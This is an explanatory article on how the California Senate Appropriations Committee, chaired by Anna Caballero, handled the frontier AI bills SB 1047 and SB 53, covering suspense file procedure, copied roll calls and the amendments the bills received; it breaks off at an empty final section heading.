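# Anna Caballero and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's votes on AI bills

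## What the committee does and who has led it

The seven-member California Senate Appropriations Committee reviews what proposed laws would cost the state. Most bills that would cost money need its approval before the full Senate can vote on them. Anna Caballero, a Democrat from Merced in the Central Valley, chaired the committee from February 2024 until the end of January 2026. In that time it voted on California's two main attempts to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, SB 1047 (Wiener, 2024) and SB 53 (Wiener, 2025), and on several smaller technology bills.

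The Appropriations Committee decides whether AI bills advance because regulation creates work for public bodies, and that work costs money. If a bill orders a department to keep a register of AI systems, write rules or investigate violations, the cost of staff brings it to the committee, whatever its subject. California Globe, a political news site, says about 80% of bills go through an Appropriations Committee.

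### From policy committee to suspense file

A Senate bill starts in a policy committee, such as Judiciary or Public Safety, where senators debate whether it is a good idea. If the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal staff, has marked the bill "keyed fiscal", it goes to Appropriations next. Appropriations staff write a committee analysis, which summarises the bill and estimates its cost. In May 2025 the committee had six principal consultants and, by one press count, 432 bills awaiting a decision, an average of 72 each.

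Cheap bills can leave almost at once. The California State Senate's *Senate Resolution No. 4* (2025) contains the chamber's standing rules for 2025–26. Under Rule 28.8, a bill goes straight to the floor if it appropriates no money and the chair determines that it adds no significant state cost and loses no significant revenue. The committee neither hears the bill nor votes on it. SB 443 (Rubio, 2025), on retirement in joint powers authorities, left this way on 7 April 2025, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2025) record. Rule 28.9 gives the chair a similar power over bills with trivial local costs, a distinction that the lobbyist Chris Micheli (2022) explains in *What Is the Difference Between Senate Rules 28.8 and 28.9?*

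Other bills get a short public hearing, usually on a Monday morning. Authors and witnesses must keep to fiscal effects and may discuss policy only if a committee member raises it. Many authors don't attend, since they can waive their presentation by letter. For example, the committee heard SB 995 (Padilla, 2024), a bill on recruiting teachers through California State University, on 15 April 2024. According to a transcript from CalMatters, a news organisation that covers state politics, Caballero noted that the bill's author had waived presentation, called for witnesses on each side, remarked that the Department of Finance had no file on the bill and, without objection, moved it to the suspense file. In April 2025 the committee moved 33 bills there in 24 minutes without debate (CalMatters, 2025).

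The suspense file is the list on which the committee parks bills above a cost threshold, to decide them together at one later hearing. Caballero signed the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26, which set out the thresholds:

- $50,000 or more in any single fiscal year from the General Fund, the state's main account, or from private funds;
- $150,000 or more in any single fiscal year from any special account or fund.

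News reports often shorten the second figure to $150,000 from "any fund", which is wrong because the General Fund has a lower limit. The same figures appear in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2021–22, so they predate Caballero's time as chair.

Both limits are very low compared with the state budget. Governor Gavin Newsom's May 2025 spending plan came to $322 billion, about six million times the $50,000 limit. The committee counts lost revenue and "cost pressures" as well as direct spending in a bill's "fiscal impact", and it disregards any offsetting income. A bill creating an AI office would therefore go on the file even if fees on developers covered the office's costs. For a pilot project, the committee counts what the programme would cost statewide.

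### The suspense hearing

The committee votes on the bills in the file at the suspense hearing, without taking testimony. It decides on Senate bills in May and Assembly bills in August. A Senate bill that passes in May can face a second suspense hearing that summer, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Senate committee handles many bills in both periods. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) covers 563 Assembly measures for 3 August 2026, an ordinary hearing held before that month's suspense decisions.

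CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the suspense hearing of 16 May 2024, shows how the session runs. Caballero went through the bills alphabetically by author, giving each bill's number, a few words of description and the motion. "Do pass" sends a bill to the floor as it stands, and "do pass as amended" sends it with changes adopted in the committee. She announced some changes as made "per the author" and others without mentioning the author. SB 1133 (Becker, 2024), on bail, had an author's amendment on the timing of review hearings, then a further amendment, not attributed to the author, to narrow the bill's scope. Caballero explained at the start that any bill she did not take up was "held under submission". The committee's written results use the phrase "hold in committee".

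To pass, a bill needs yes votes from a majority of the committee's whole membership, which is four of seven senators, regardless of how many are present. A senator with no recorded vote counts as neither a yes nor a no. One of Caballero's own bills that morning, SB 1420 (Caballero, 2024), on hydrogen, passed 4–0, with the minimum number of votes.

Reading out seven names for every bill would take most of a day, so the committee reuses earlier roll calls. On 16 May 2024, the first bill, SB 1143 (Allen, 2024), on household hazardous waste, passed 5–2, and the second, SB 1231 (Allen, 2024), on product packaging, passed 7–0. For the rest of the session, Caballero "substituted" the 7–0 vote for bills with unanimous support and the 5–2 vote for bills the committee's two Republicans opposed. She called a new roll mainly when the members' votes split differently.

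A senator who objects to a copied vote has to speak up, as Brian Jones, the Republican vice-chair, did on SB 1298 (Cortese, 2024), a bill on power plants for data centres. Caballero had already declared it approved 7–0 when Jones moved to reconsider, and the new roll call was 6–0. A 7–0 vote on an AI bill can therefore be a copy of the vote on packaging, which makes it weak evidence of what any one senator thought about AI. A separate roll call is stronger evidence, because somebody on the committee wanted to vote differently or not at all.

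Afterwards, staff post the results online and attach an addendum with the revised cost to the analysis of each amended bill. Surviving bills go to second reading, then to third reading and a vote of the full Senate. A bill held in committee usually dies for the session, although the committee keeps a few as "two-year bills" to work on the following year. The Senate can pull a bill out of committee against the committee's wishes with 21 votes, a majority of the whole chamber.

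Most bills get through the committee. *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit* (Gillmore, 2024) reports that it held 87 of 341 bills in May 2024, about a quarter. A year later, with the state facing a $12 billion deficit, the committee stopped 29% of 432 bills, according to CalMatters (2025).

### What the chair controls

The chair sets hearing dates for bills, can limit testimony, decides which bills qualify for Rule 28.8 and, with two days' notice, brings bills on the suspense file up for a vote. The last power is the most important because a bill needs the votes of four senators on a public roll call to pass, but can be held without a vote.

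The chair may not decide alone. Legislators settle the results in private before the hearing. Micheli told CalMatters that in those weeks lobbyists talk to the committee's staff and members, "particularly the chair", whom he called the most influential of them. The chair owes the post to the President pro Tempore, the Senate's leader, who appoints the chair, vice-chair and members of nearly every committee. The published results don't show how much of a decision was the chair's own judgment and how much was the leader's.

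### Three chairs since 2023

Anthony Portantino, a Democrat from La Cañada Flintridge, was chair of the California Senate Appropriations Committee at its suspense hearing on 18 May 2023, as the committee's *Agenda* (2023) confirms. He was still chair at the start of 2024, according to CASBO, an association of school business officials.

Mike McGuire became President pro Tempore on 5 February 2024. Jefferson Public Radio's *New California Senate leader Mike McGuire picks his team* (2024) reports that he announced his new committee chairs three days later. He gave Appropriations to Caballero, whom CalMatters (2024) described as a close ally. The Senate Rules Committee was to ratify the memberships on 14 February, according to McGuire's release, posted by the City of Riverside (2024). In the same reshuffle, Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat behind SB 1047 and SB 53, became chair of the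 budget committee. Wiener had sat on Appropriations in 2023, so he already knew its procedure when his own AI bills came before it.

Monique Limón, McGuire's successor, announced her committee appointments on 23 December 2025, as KEYT's *State Senate Leader Monique Limón Announces Next Sessions’ Committee Assignments* (2025) reported. Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Riverside, became chair of Appropriations on 1 February 2026, and Caballero became chair of the Agriculture Committee. In a statement published by Westside Connect, a local news site in her district, Caballero thanked McGuire for his trust during her time at Appropriations. Limón's list also includes a committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection, which the Senate's 2025 rules did not list as a standing committee.

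The procedure has stayed the same under Cervantes. *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the results for 14 May 2026 with one motion for each bill, such as "do pass" for SB 865 (Ashby, 2026) and "hold in committee" for SB 870 (Cortese, 2026).

The table draws on the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Committee Member Contact Information* for 2024, its *Agenda* (2025) for May 2025, and the Office of Senator Monique Limón's *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments* for 2026.

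| Seat | Spring 2024 | May 2025 | From 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Anna Caballero (D) | Anna Caballero (D) | Sabrina Cervantes (D) |
| Vice-chair | Brian Jones (R) | Kelly Seyarto (R) | Kelly Seyarto (R) |
| Members | Angelique Ashby (D) | Christopher Cabaldon (D) | Christopher Cabaldon (D) |
| | Josh Becker (D) | Megan Dahle (R) | Megan Dahle (R) |
| | Steven Bradford (D) | Tim Grayson (D) | Tim Grayson (D) |
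| | Kelly Seyarto (R) | Laura Richardson (D) | Laura Richardson (D) |
| | Aisha Wahab (D) | Aisha Wahab (D) | Aisha Wahab (D) |

Democrats held five of the seven seats throughout, so they could pass a bill without Republican support even if one Democrat did not vote for it. Four of the seven members changed between spring 2024 and May 2025, and only Caballero, Seyarto and Wahab were on the committee for both SB 1047 and SB 53.

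### Caballero and the chair's task

Caballero represents the 14th Senate District, which covers parts of Merced, Fresno and Madera Counties, and says her Senate work centres on working families in a largely rural, agricultural area. Her bills only partly fit that description. Sixteen were on the suspense file in May 2025, including proposals for long-term water supply targets, a fusion research hub, a state programme to buy carbon dioxide removal and a state infrastructure corporation. None of the sixteen has artificial intelligence in its title. Two years earlier she carried a bill for a community college report on the blockchain industry.

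Caballero has described the chair's job in terms of money. In her office's statement *Senator Anna M. Caballero Assumes Position as Chair of Appropriations Committee*, she called it her "duty to evaluate hundreds of Senate and Assembly bills" so that California invests its resources where people need them most. She opened the suspense hearing of 16 May 2024 by warning that the next couple of years would be difficult. She said the state would have to support working families "while living within our means" and thanked colleagues who had worked to reduce the cost of bills they cared about. In May 2025 she again pointed to the deficit and spoke of "difficult choices", then left to catch a flight without discussing her approach with reporters. In these remarks she explained why the committee had to hold some bills, but not how it chose which ones.

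### The complaint about secrecy

Critics of the suspense file, including legislators from both parties, object to that gap. Jones, by then the Senate's Republican leader, called the process "anti-democratic" after the committee stopped his bill on elderly parole for sex offenders in May 2025. Corey Jackson, a Democratic Assembly member whose child tax credit bill died on the suspense file, has called the process corrupt. When asked who had killed his bill, he said that in many cases you don't know. CalMatters found that only 25 of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session were killed by a majority of lawmakers voting no.

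Technology bills had died this way before Caballero took over. AB 2408 (Cunningham, 2022), on children's addiction to social media, easily passed the Assembly and the Senate Judiciary Committee but died in Senate Appropriations without a vote or public explanation, according to The Sacramento Bee's *California lawmakers use secretive process to kill would-be laws*.

The argument for the procedure is that if a committee approved costly bills one at a time as they arrived, the early ones could use up money that a better bill needed in May. *Suspense file*, a definition from CHBRP, the state programme that analyses health insurance bills, describes the purpose as letting legislators consider expensive bills together, against the revenue available. Mike Gatto, a former chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, said his mandate was to weigh costs against benefits for the good of the state,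 and that he lost friends over it. After he held one fellow Democrat's bill, that colleague campaigned against him.

Lorena Gonzalez, who once held the same Assembly post, rejects the word "secretive" because anyone can read the analyses and weigh in. She has a point about the staff's cost estimates, which the public can look up. But she also recalled policy committee chairs bringing her lists of bills they had failed to kill and wanted her to stop, for reasons that had little to do with the budget. In 2024, some Democrats also disputed the estimates, accusing the Newsom administration of inflating the cost of health bills it disliked so that they would die on the suspense file. The administration denied this. The committee does not publish how it ranks bills against one another, although comparing them was the original reason for having a suspense file.

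## SB 1047 in 2024: a 5–0 vote and a smaller state office

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, the day before McGuire named Caballero chair of Appropriations. Two policy committees approved the bill in April, Judiciary by 9–0 and Governmental Organization by 11–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). It reached Appropriations on 23 April. Wiener amended it on 30 April, and the committee considered that version. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

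### What the bill required and what would cost the state money

The bill was meant to make AI developers put "appropriate safeguards and policies into place to prevent critical harms", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a letter from ten business groups that opposed the bill, describes the 30 April version. It applied to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in 2024 or expected to perform as well as such models. Until a developer could rule out a "hazardous capability" in a planned model, such as making it much easier to create a biological weapon, it had to follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It also had to report safety incidents and certify its safety findings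 to the state under penalty of perjury. Operators of large computing clusters had to collect information about customers who might train a frontier model. The Attorney General could sue, and civil penalties could reach 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Most of these duties fell on companies, but two other parts of the bill required work by the state. The first was the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology. It would receive the developers' certifications, develop safety tests and benchmarks, issue guidance by July 2026 on which models the law covered, and update that guidance at least every two years. The second was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, which the department would plan with the help of consultants.

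The committee's staff estimated the bill's cost in an analysis dated 3 May and issued a second analysis on 16 May, the day of the vote, according to the document list in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The estimate must have been above the committee's threshold, because the bill went to the suspense file, but that threshold is too low to reveal much about the real cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), for the hearing of 18 June, gives no figure. Its fiscal section contains only a note that the bill was "keyed fiscal". Opponents put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

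CalCompute's cost was harder to estimate than the Division's because it depended on a plan that nobody had yet written. In the June version of the bill, the consultants' tasks included working out the cost of supporting the computing platforms and recommending how large CalCompute should be. An earlier text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), let the Division charge fees, although the committee disregards such income.

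### The hearing of 6 May

The committee had 99 bills on its agenda on 6 May 2024. Caballero said three were eligible for an immediate vote and the rest were candidates for the suspense file, according to CalMatters. Wiener did not present SB 1047, which was routine because presentations had been waived for all the suspense candidates. The Department of Finance, which could have given its own view of the costs, had no file on any of the 99 bills and sent nobody to the hearing.

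Wiener was also a member of the committee that day, substituting for Angelique Ashby. The committee's agenda listed him as a member and omitted Ashby. His own bills came first among the suspense candidates, with SB 1047 third.

The public hearing on the bill took well under a minute. The lobbyist Chris Micheli said the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce supported it, but gave no reasons. Caballero asked for other supporters and then for opponents. Nobody came forward, and she moved the bill to the suspense file "without objection".

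LegiScan records this step as a 7–0 vote, but the committee did not call the roll, and the number means that no one objected. Minutes earlier, two other bills had received only three votes each, and Caballero had left them open for absent members. Wiener had not arrived when the hearing began. The 7–0 is not evidence that seven senators, or the committee's two Republicans, supported SB 1047, because a bill above the threshold goes to the suspense file whatever the members think of it. For the same reason, Wiener's temporary seat made no visible difference to the outcome. The committee's agenda for 16 May listed Ashby again, so Wiener had no vote when the committee decided on his bill.

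### The opposition letter of 8 May

No witnesses opposed the bill on 6 May, but two days later the ten business groups wrote to the committee's members to oppose it. The signers included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and SIIA, a software trade association. Ronak Daylami, a policy advocate at the California Chamber, signed on the coalition's behalf. Business was divided, since the Los Angeles chamber supported the bill. The groups had missed the only hearing at which the committee took testimony on SB 1047, but a letter could still reach members and staff before the decision.

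Nearly all of the letter is about policy. The coalition argued that:

- regulation of frontier models belonged to the federal government, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology was already writing guidelines;
- terms such as "hazardous capability" and "reasonable margin for safety" were too vague to comply with;
- developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, which would discourage them from releasing models openly;
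- the penalties, including deletion of a model and possible criminal liability for perjury, were too harsh.

The groups also dismissed one of Wiener's recent concessions as a change of terminology. Earlier versions had required a "positive safety determination" before training, and the 30 April version replaced it with an optional "limited duty exemption". The coalition said the conditions for the two were almost the same.

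Under the committee's rules, a witness could not have made most of these arguments at the hearing unless a member raised them first. The arguments relevant to the committee's task are in the last paragraph, where the groups called it "an incredibly challenging budget year" and said the bill would cost the state "tens of millions of dollars", naming the Division and CalCompute. They added that hostile regulation would drive AI companies elsewhere and cost California future tax revenue.

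Neither cost argument came with much evidence. The coalition did not show how it reached its figure, divide it between the Division and CalCompute, or say whether it was a one-off or annual cost. It also left out the fees the Division could charge. The revenue argument was even more speculative because it depended on how many companies would leave and how much tax they would otherwise have paid. It was still relevant to the committee, which counts lost revenue.

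The Assembly privacy committee's staff answered several of the policy objections in June. They wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. They also said that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so open-source users would not receive a model with a built-in kill switch. But part of their answer relied on a rule limiting the bill to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The definition that the coalition had quoted in May contained no such minimum.

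### The vote of 16 May

SB 1047 came up near the end of the suspense hearing on 16 May. Caballero had already passed eight other Wiener bills by reusing earlier votes. For SB 1047, she announced a "do pass as amended" motion, with amendments "to delete specified provisions" relating to the Frontier Model Division, and asked for a roll call.

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) gives the result by name:

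| Senator | Party | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Caballero | Democrat | Aye |
| Angelique Ashby | Democrat | Aye |
| Josh Becker | Democrat | Aye |
| Steven Bradford | Democrat | Aye |
| Aisha Wahab | Democrat | Aye |
| Brian Jones | Republican | No vote recorded |
| Kelly Seyarto | Republican | No vote recorded |

Because this was a separate roll call, each of the five Democrats answered to their own name on this bill.

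The deletion was probably an author's amendment. In the CalMatters transcript, Caballero introduces it as "for the author", most likely a slip for "per the author", the phrase she used all morning. If so, Wiener had accepted the change before the hearing, but he may have either proposed it himself or agreed to it in return for the committee's approval. On another of his bills that day, SB 960 (Wiener, 2024), on street design, Caballero announced an author's amendment and then a further amendment that she did not attribute to the author. She announced no further amendment to SB 1047.

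Wiener chaired the budget committee, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee still held two of his bills at the same hearing: SB 912 (Wiener, 2024), on field drug tests, and SB 1012 (Wiener, 2024), on psychedelics.

### The two Republicans

All seven members were present for the quorum call at the start of the hearing. "We are all here, which is great," Caballero said. The vote trackers do not show whether Jones and Seyarto were in the room for SB 1047 and stayed silent or had stepped out during a long session. Open States lists both senators under "other", while LegiScan counts two absences, a label it also applies to members who were present but did not vote.

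Jones and Seyarto have no recorded vote on SB 1047, which does not mean they opposed it. Caballero repeatedly copied a 5–2 vote "with Republicans voting no" to other bills that morning, including SB 957 (Wiener, 2024), about data on sexual orientation. She could have copied it to SB 1047 if the two senators had wanted to oppose the bill, or copied the 7–0 vote if they had supported it. She called the roll instead, which suggests that the committee knew neither result would fit.

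Senators commonly withheld votes that day, and not only on AI bills. The committee also voted 5–0 to pass SB 1042 (Roth, 2024), on clinical placements for nurses, and SB 990 (Padilla, 2024), on emergency planning for LGBTQ+ people. A senator can decline to support a bill by not voting, without going on record against it.

Neither Republican gave a reason when SB 1047 came up, and the result followed directly after the roll call. Members could explain a vote even at a hearing without testimony, as Bradford did shortly afterwards when he said he had "great concerns" about SB 1327 (Glazer, 2024) but would vote aye for now. SB 1047 had gone through all three Senate committees without a vote against, which suggests the Republicans were more cautious than firmly opposed.

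### What remained of the Frontier Model Division

The Division remained in the bill after the May amendment. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of 18 June describes an office that could review developers' certifications each year, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, publish anonymised safety reports and charge fees to cover its reasonable costs.

The duty to develop new safety tests and benchmarks appears in the coalition's letter but not in the June list. The Senate committee may have deleted it, or Wiener may have removed it when he amended the bill again in the Assembly on 5 June. Caballero's announcement covered only the Division, so CalCompute stayed in the bill, even though opponents had named it as one of the two sources of cost. Because CalCompute stayed, it is less likely that the amendment was meant only to save money. A cut to the Division also addressed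 the coalition's complaint that a new state regulator would produce rules inconsistent with federal ones.

The Assembly soon began to enlarge the office that Caballero's committee had reduced. Under the privacy committee's proposed amendments, the Division would accredit outside auditors and, from 2027, update the bill's definition of covered models. A five-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency would supervise the Division.

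### Caballero's other votes, and the Assembly's own Appropriations Committee

Caballero also sat on the Judiciary Committee, and Open States records her voting aye when it approved SB 1047 on 2 April, before the bill reached Appropriations. Ashby and Wahab sat on both committees too and voted aye each time. Three of the five votes in Appropriations on 16 May therefore came from senators who had already backed the bill in a committee that judged its policy. Judiciary's two Republicans, Roger Niello and Scott Wilk, had no recorded vote there, and neither did Jones and Seyarto in Appropriations. The full Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, with seven senators not recorded.

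SB 1047 then went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which is separate from Caballero's Senate committee. Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, chaired its suspense hearing on 15 August. According to CalMatters, Wicks announced author's amendments to change the reporting and auditing requirements and to narrow the CalCompute provisions. She did not mention the Division, but the amendments removed it and moved some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency. They also replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, which met another of the coalition's objections.

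The table combines the CalMatters transcripts with the dates and totals from BillSponsor.

| | Senate Appropriations | Assembly Appropriations |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Anna Caballero | Buffy Wicks |
| Placed on suspense file | 6 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 |
| Suspense hearing | 16 May 2024 | 15 August 2024 |
| Vote | 5–0 | 11–3 |
| Frontier Model Division | Some provisions deleted | Removed from the bill |
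| CalCompute | No change announced | Scope narrowed |

The California Legislature's final text kept the Board of Frontier Models. Developers would now send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would write the regulations, subject to the board's approval. A consortium would design a framework for CalCompute, but only if a later budget provided the money. Both costly parts that had brought the bill to Caballero's committee were now much smaller, and the Assembly had made most of the cuts.

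The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30–9 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

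## SB 53 in 2025: a vote on an early version of the law

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto of SB 1047. The bill later became California's frontier AI law. The version that reached Caballero's committee in April 2025 contained a plan for CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, both adapted from SB 1047. It did not yet require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

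### The bill in spring 2025

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill's 27 March text, which went on to Appropriations. That version would set up a 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the state agency that includes the Department of Technology. The consortium would design a framework for a computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. It would report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and then disband. The bill would not create the cluster itself, and the consortium could start only if the Legislature funded it in a budget or another measure.

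The whistleblower rules covered companies that had trained a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, with computing power costing $100 million or more. These companies could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a "critical risk", or punish them for doing so. They also had to give staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The bill's sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) argued that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to notice a danger, but that confidentiality agreements could keep them silent.

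This version had little opposition. The Governmental Organization Committee approved it 13–0 on 25 March. Judiciary did the same on 8 April and recommended it for the consent calendar, the list for uncontroversial bills. The Senate had received no letters against it by 23 May. A year earlier, ten business groups had written to Appropriations about SB 1047.

The timing also explains why the safety duties were missing. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener then added parts of it to the bill, after Caballero's committee had voted.

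### What the committee expected it to cost

The committee's analysis is on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that collects the bill's texts and staff papers. GovOps, the only agency to supply a figure, estimated that the consortium would cost the General Fund $2.5 million to $7.5 million, depending on the scale of the framework. The money would pay for a project management team, outside experts, research and planning. Even the lower figure is 50 times the committee's $50,000 threshold for the suspense file.

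That estimate covered only the planning of CalCompute. Nobody had yet worked out what the cluster would cost to build and run, which the consortium was supposed to estimate in its report. The range was also rough, and GovOps later gave the Assembly a single figure of $2.5 million but could not break it down, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

The Senate committee's staff paid much less attention to whistleblowers. Nine of the eleven points in their summary of the proposed law concern CalCompute, and one concerns the whistleblower protections. The original analysis listed no cost for those protections. The addendum of 23 May did, citing "unknown, potentially significant" pressure on the courts from lawsuits under the bill, but it named no agency as the source.

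### The hearing of 21 April

All but one of the 63 bills on the committee's agenda on 21 April 2025 were candidates for the suspense file. Wiener and the other candidates' authors had waived their presentations. Caballero explained their absence to the audience: "This is about the budget, not about the merits of the Bill."

Nobody testified on SB 53. According to the CalMatters transcript, Caballero called for supporters and then opponents, heard no questions from the committee, and moved the bill to the suspense file without objection. Neither the sponsors nor GovOps spoke, and nobody mentioned the cost estimate.

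Testimony would probably have made no difference that day. Dozens of people lined up to support Caballero's own bill SB 509 (Caballero, 2025), on foreign governments' intimidation of people in California. It went to the suspense file too, and she told them, "This is my Bill, but it goes to suspense anyway."

*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Apr 21, 2025* (2025) records a 6–0 vote to place SB 53 on the file, the same count as for every other bill placed there that day. The committee did not call the roll, just as it had not for the 7–0 vote on SB 1047 a year earlier.

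### The vote of 23 May

Caballero opened the suspense hearing on 23 May by announcing that Megan Dahle, one of the committee's two Republicans, would be absent. She described SB 53 only as "Cal Compute". The motion was "do pass as amended", with author's amendments to "clarify definitions, specify additional prohibited activities for developers and make other technical changes". She then applied the roll call from SB 663 (Allen, 2025), a bill on property tax relief after that winter's fires, to SB 53 and declared SB 53 approved 6–0.

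The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 23, 2025* (2025) confirm the motion and the count. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a staff paper written for the full Senate, gives the names:

| Senator | Party | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Caballero | Democrat | Aye |
| Christopher Cabaldon | Democrat | Aye |
| Tim Grayson | Democrat | Aye |
| Laura Richardson | Democrat | Aye |
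| Aisha Wahab | Democrat | Aye |
| Kelly Seyarto | Republican | Aye |
| Megan Dahle | Republican | No vote recorded (absent) |

The committee copied the six ayes from its vote on a tax bill, so they are weaker evidence of support than the separate roll call on SB 1047.

The addendum describes the amendments in more detail than Caballero did, and most of them strengthened the bill. They protected employees who reported a risk to their own managers. They also barred developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess or manage critical risks, or those firms' employees. Another amendment stopped developers from using contracts to block disclosures that existing labour law protected.

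None of these changes reduced the cost. GovOps's estimate stayed the same, and the only new item was the possible burden on the courts. The committee held two of Wiener's other bills that morning. SB 53 probably fared better partly because its main expense depended on a later decision to fund the consortium, so the committee could approve the bill without committing the state to pay for it.

### How the Republicans voted

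Seyarto was the only senator whose position changed between the two bills. He had no recorded vote on SB 1047 in May 2024 but was counted as an aye on SB 53. Although his aye was copied from an earlier vote, Caballero could have recorded him differently if he did not support the bill. Throughout the hearing, she reused a 5–1 vote "with Senator Seyarto voting no" for bills he opposed, and on some others she called a separate roll in which he did not vote.

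Dahle did not vote because she was away for the whole hearing. She had not voted on the bill in the Governmental Organization Committee either, but she voted for it on the Senate floor five days after the Appropriations hearing. Brian Jones, the other Republican without a recorded vote on SB 1047, had left Appropriations by 2025. He voted for SB 53 in Governmental Organization and on the floor.

The most likely reason for this change is the bill's content. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not create a regulator or require developers to be able to shut down their models. Neither Seyarto nor Dahle explained their position at the committee's hearings on the bill.

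### How it became a transparency law

The full Senate passed SB 53 37–0 on 28 May. Three Democrats had no recorded vote, including Sabrina Cervantes, who would later succeed Caballero as committee chair. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12–0 on 1 July, still with no registered opposition.

Wiener rewrote the bill a week later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for its 16 July hearing, describes the new text. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, issue a transparency report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. By the July hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it unless Wiener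 changed it.

The dates and votes in this table come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the descriptions come from the legislative texts and analyses.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Main effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations, 6–0 | Strengthened whistleblower protections |
| 28 May | Senate floor, 37–0 | Sent the whistleblower and CalCompute bill to the Assembly |
| 8 July | Wiener's amendments | Added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting |
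| 17 July | Assembly privacy committee's amendments | Added yearly audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million |
| 2 September | Amendments after an 11–1 vote in Assembly Appropriations | Removed the audits |
| 5 September | Assembly floor amendments | Moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and narrowed whistleblower protections |
| 12 September | Assembly floor, 59–7 | Approved the final text |
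| 13 September | Senate floor, 29–8 | Accepted the Assembly's changes |

Most of the transparency act's duties had been in the bill since July, although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses credits the amendments of 5 September with creating the act. Those amendments mainly softened and reorganised the duties. Safety protocols became "frontier AI frameworks", and developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models used internally, but would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders, including the Newsom administration, according to the CalMatters transcript.

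### Did Caballero's committee approve the frontier AI law?

The rewritten bill never returned to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Every committee referral after 28 May was in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists only two staff analyses from Senate Appropriations, dated 18 April and 23 May. After the Assembly finished with the bill, it went straight to the Senate floor, where senators could only accept or reject the changes.

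*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, describes what became the final text. The table compares that text with the version Caballero's committee approved.

| | Approved by the committee on 23 May | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
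| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it, if funded | A consortium to plan it, if funded |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and outside firms that help manage critical risks | Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Transparency report for a new model | Not required | Required |
| Critical safety incidents | No reporting duty | Report to the state within 15 days |
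| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The committee approved an early version of California's frontier AI bill, so it is misleading to say that it approved the law. CalCompute was the only major part of that version to survive largely intact. The committee strengthened the whistleblower protections for outside firms in May, but the Assembly later excluded contractors from the protections. The committee never voted on the safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reporting for which the law is best known, so its 6–0 vote doesn't show what members thought of those requirements. By September, eight senators opposed the bill.

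The committee also never reviewed the cost of enforcing them. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations did, using the July version. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, expected to spend about $1.1 million in 2025–26 and then $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. This expense was permanent, unlike the cost of planning CalCompute, and the department said it could not do the work without extra money.

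Even that estimate was partly out of date by the final vote, because the 5 September amendments had moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. A week later, the Senate's floor analysis still repeated the Department of Justice's figures and gave none for the Office of Emergency Services.

### Caballero's own votes

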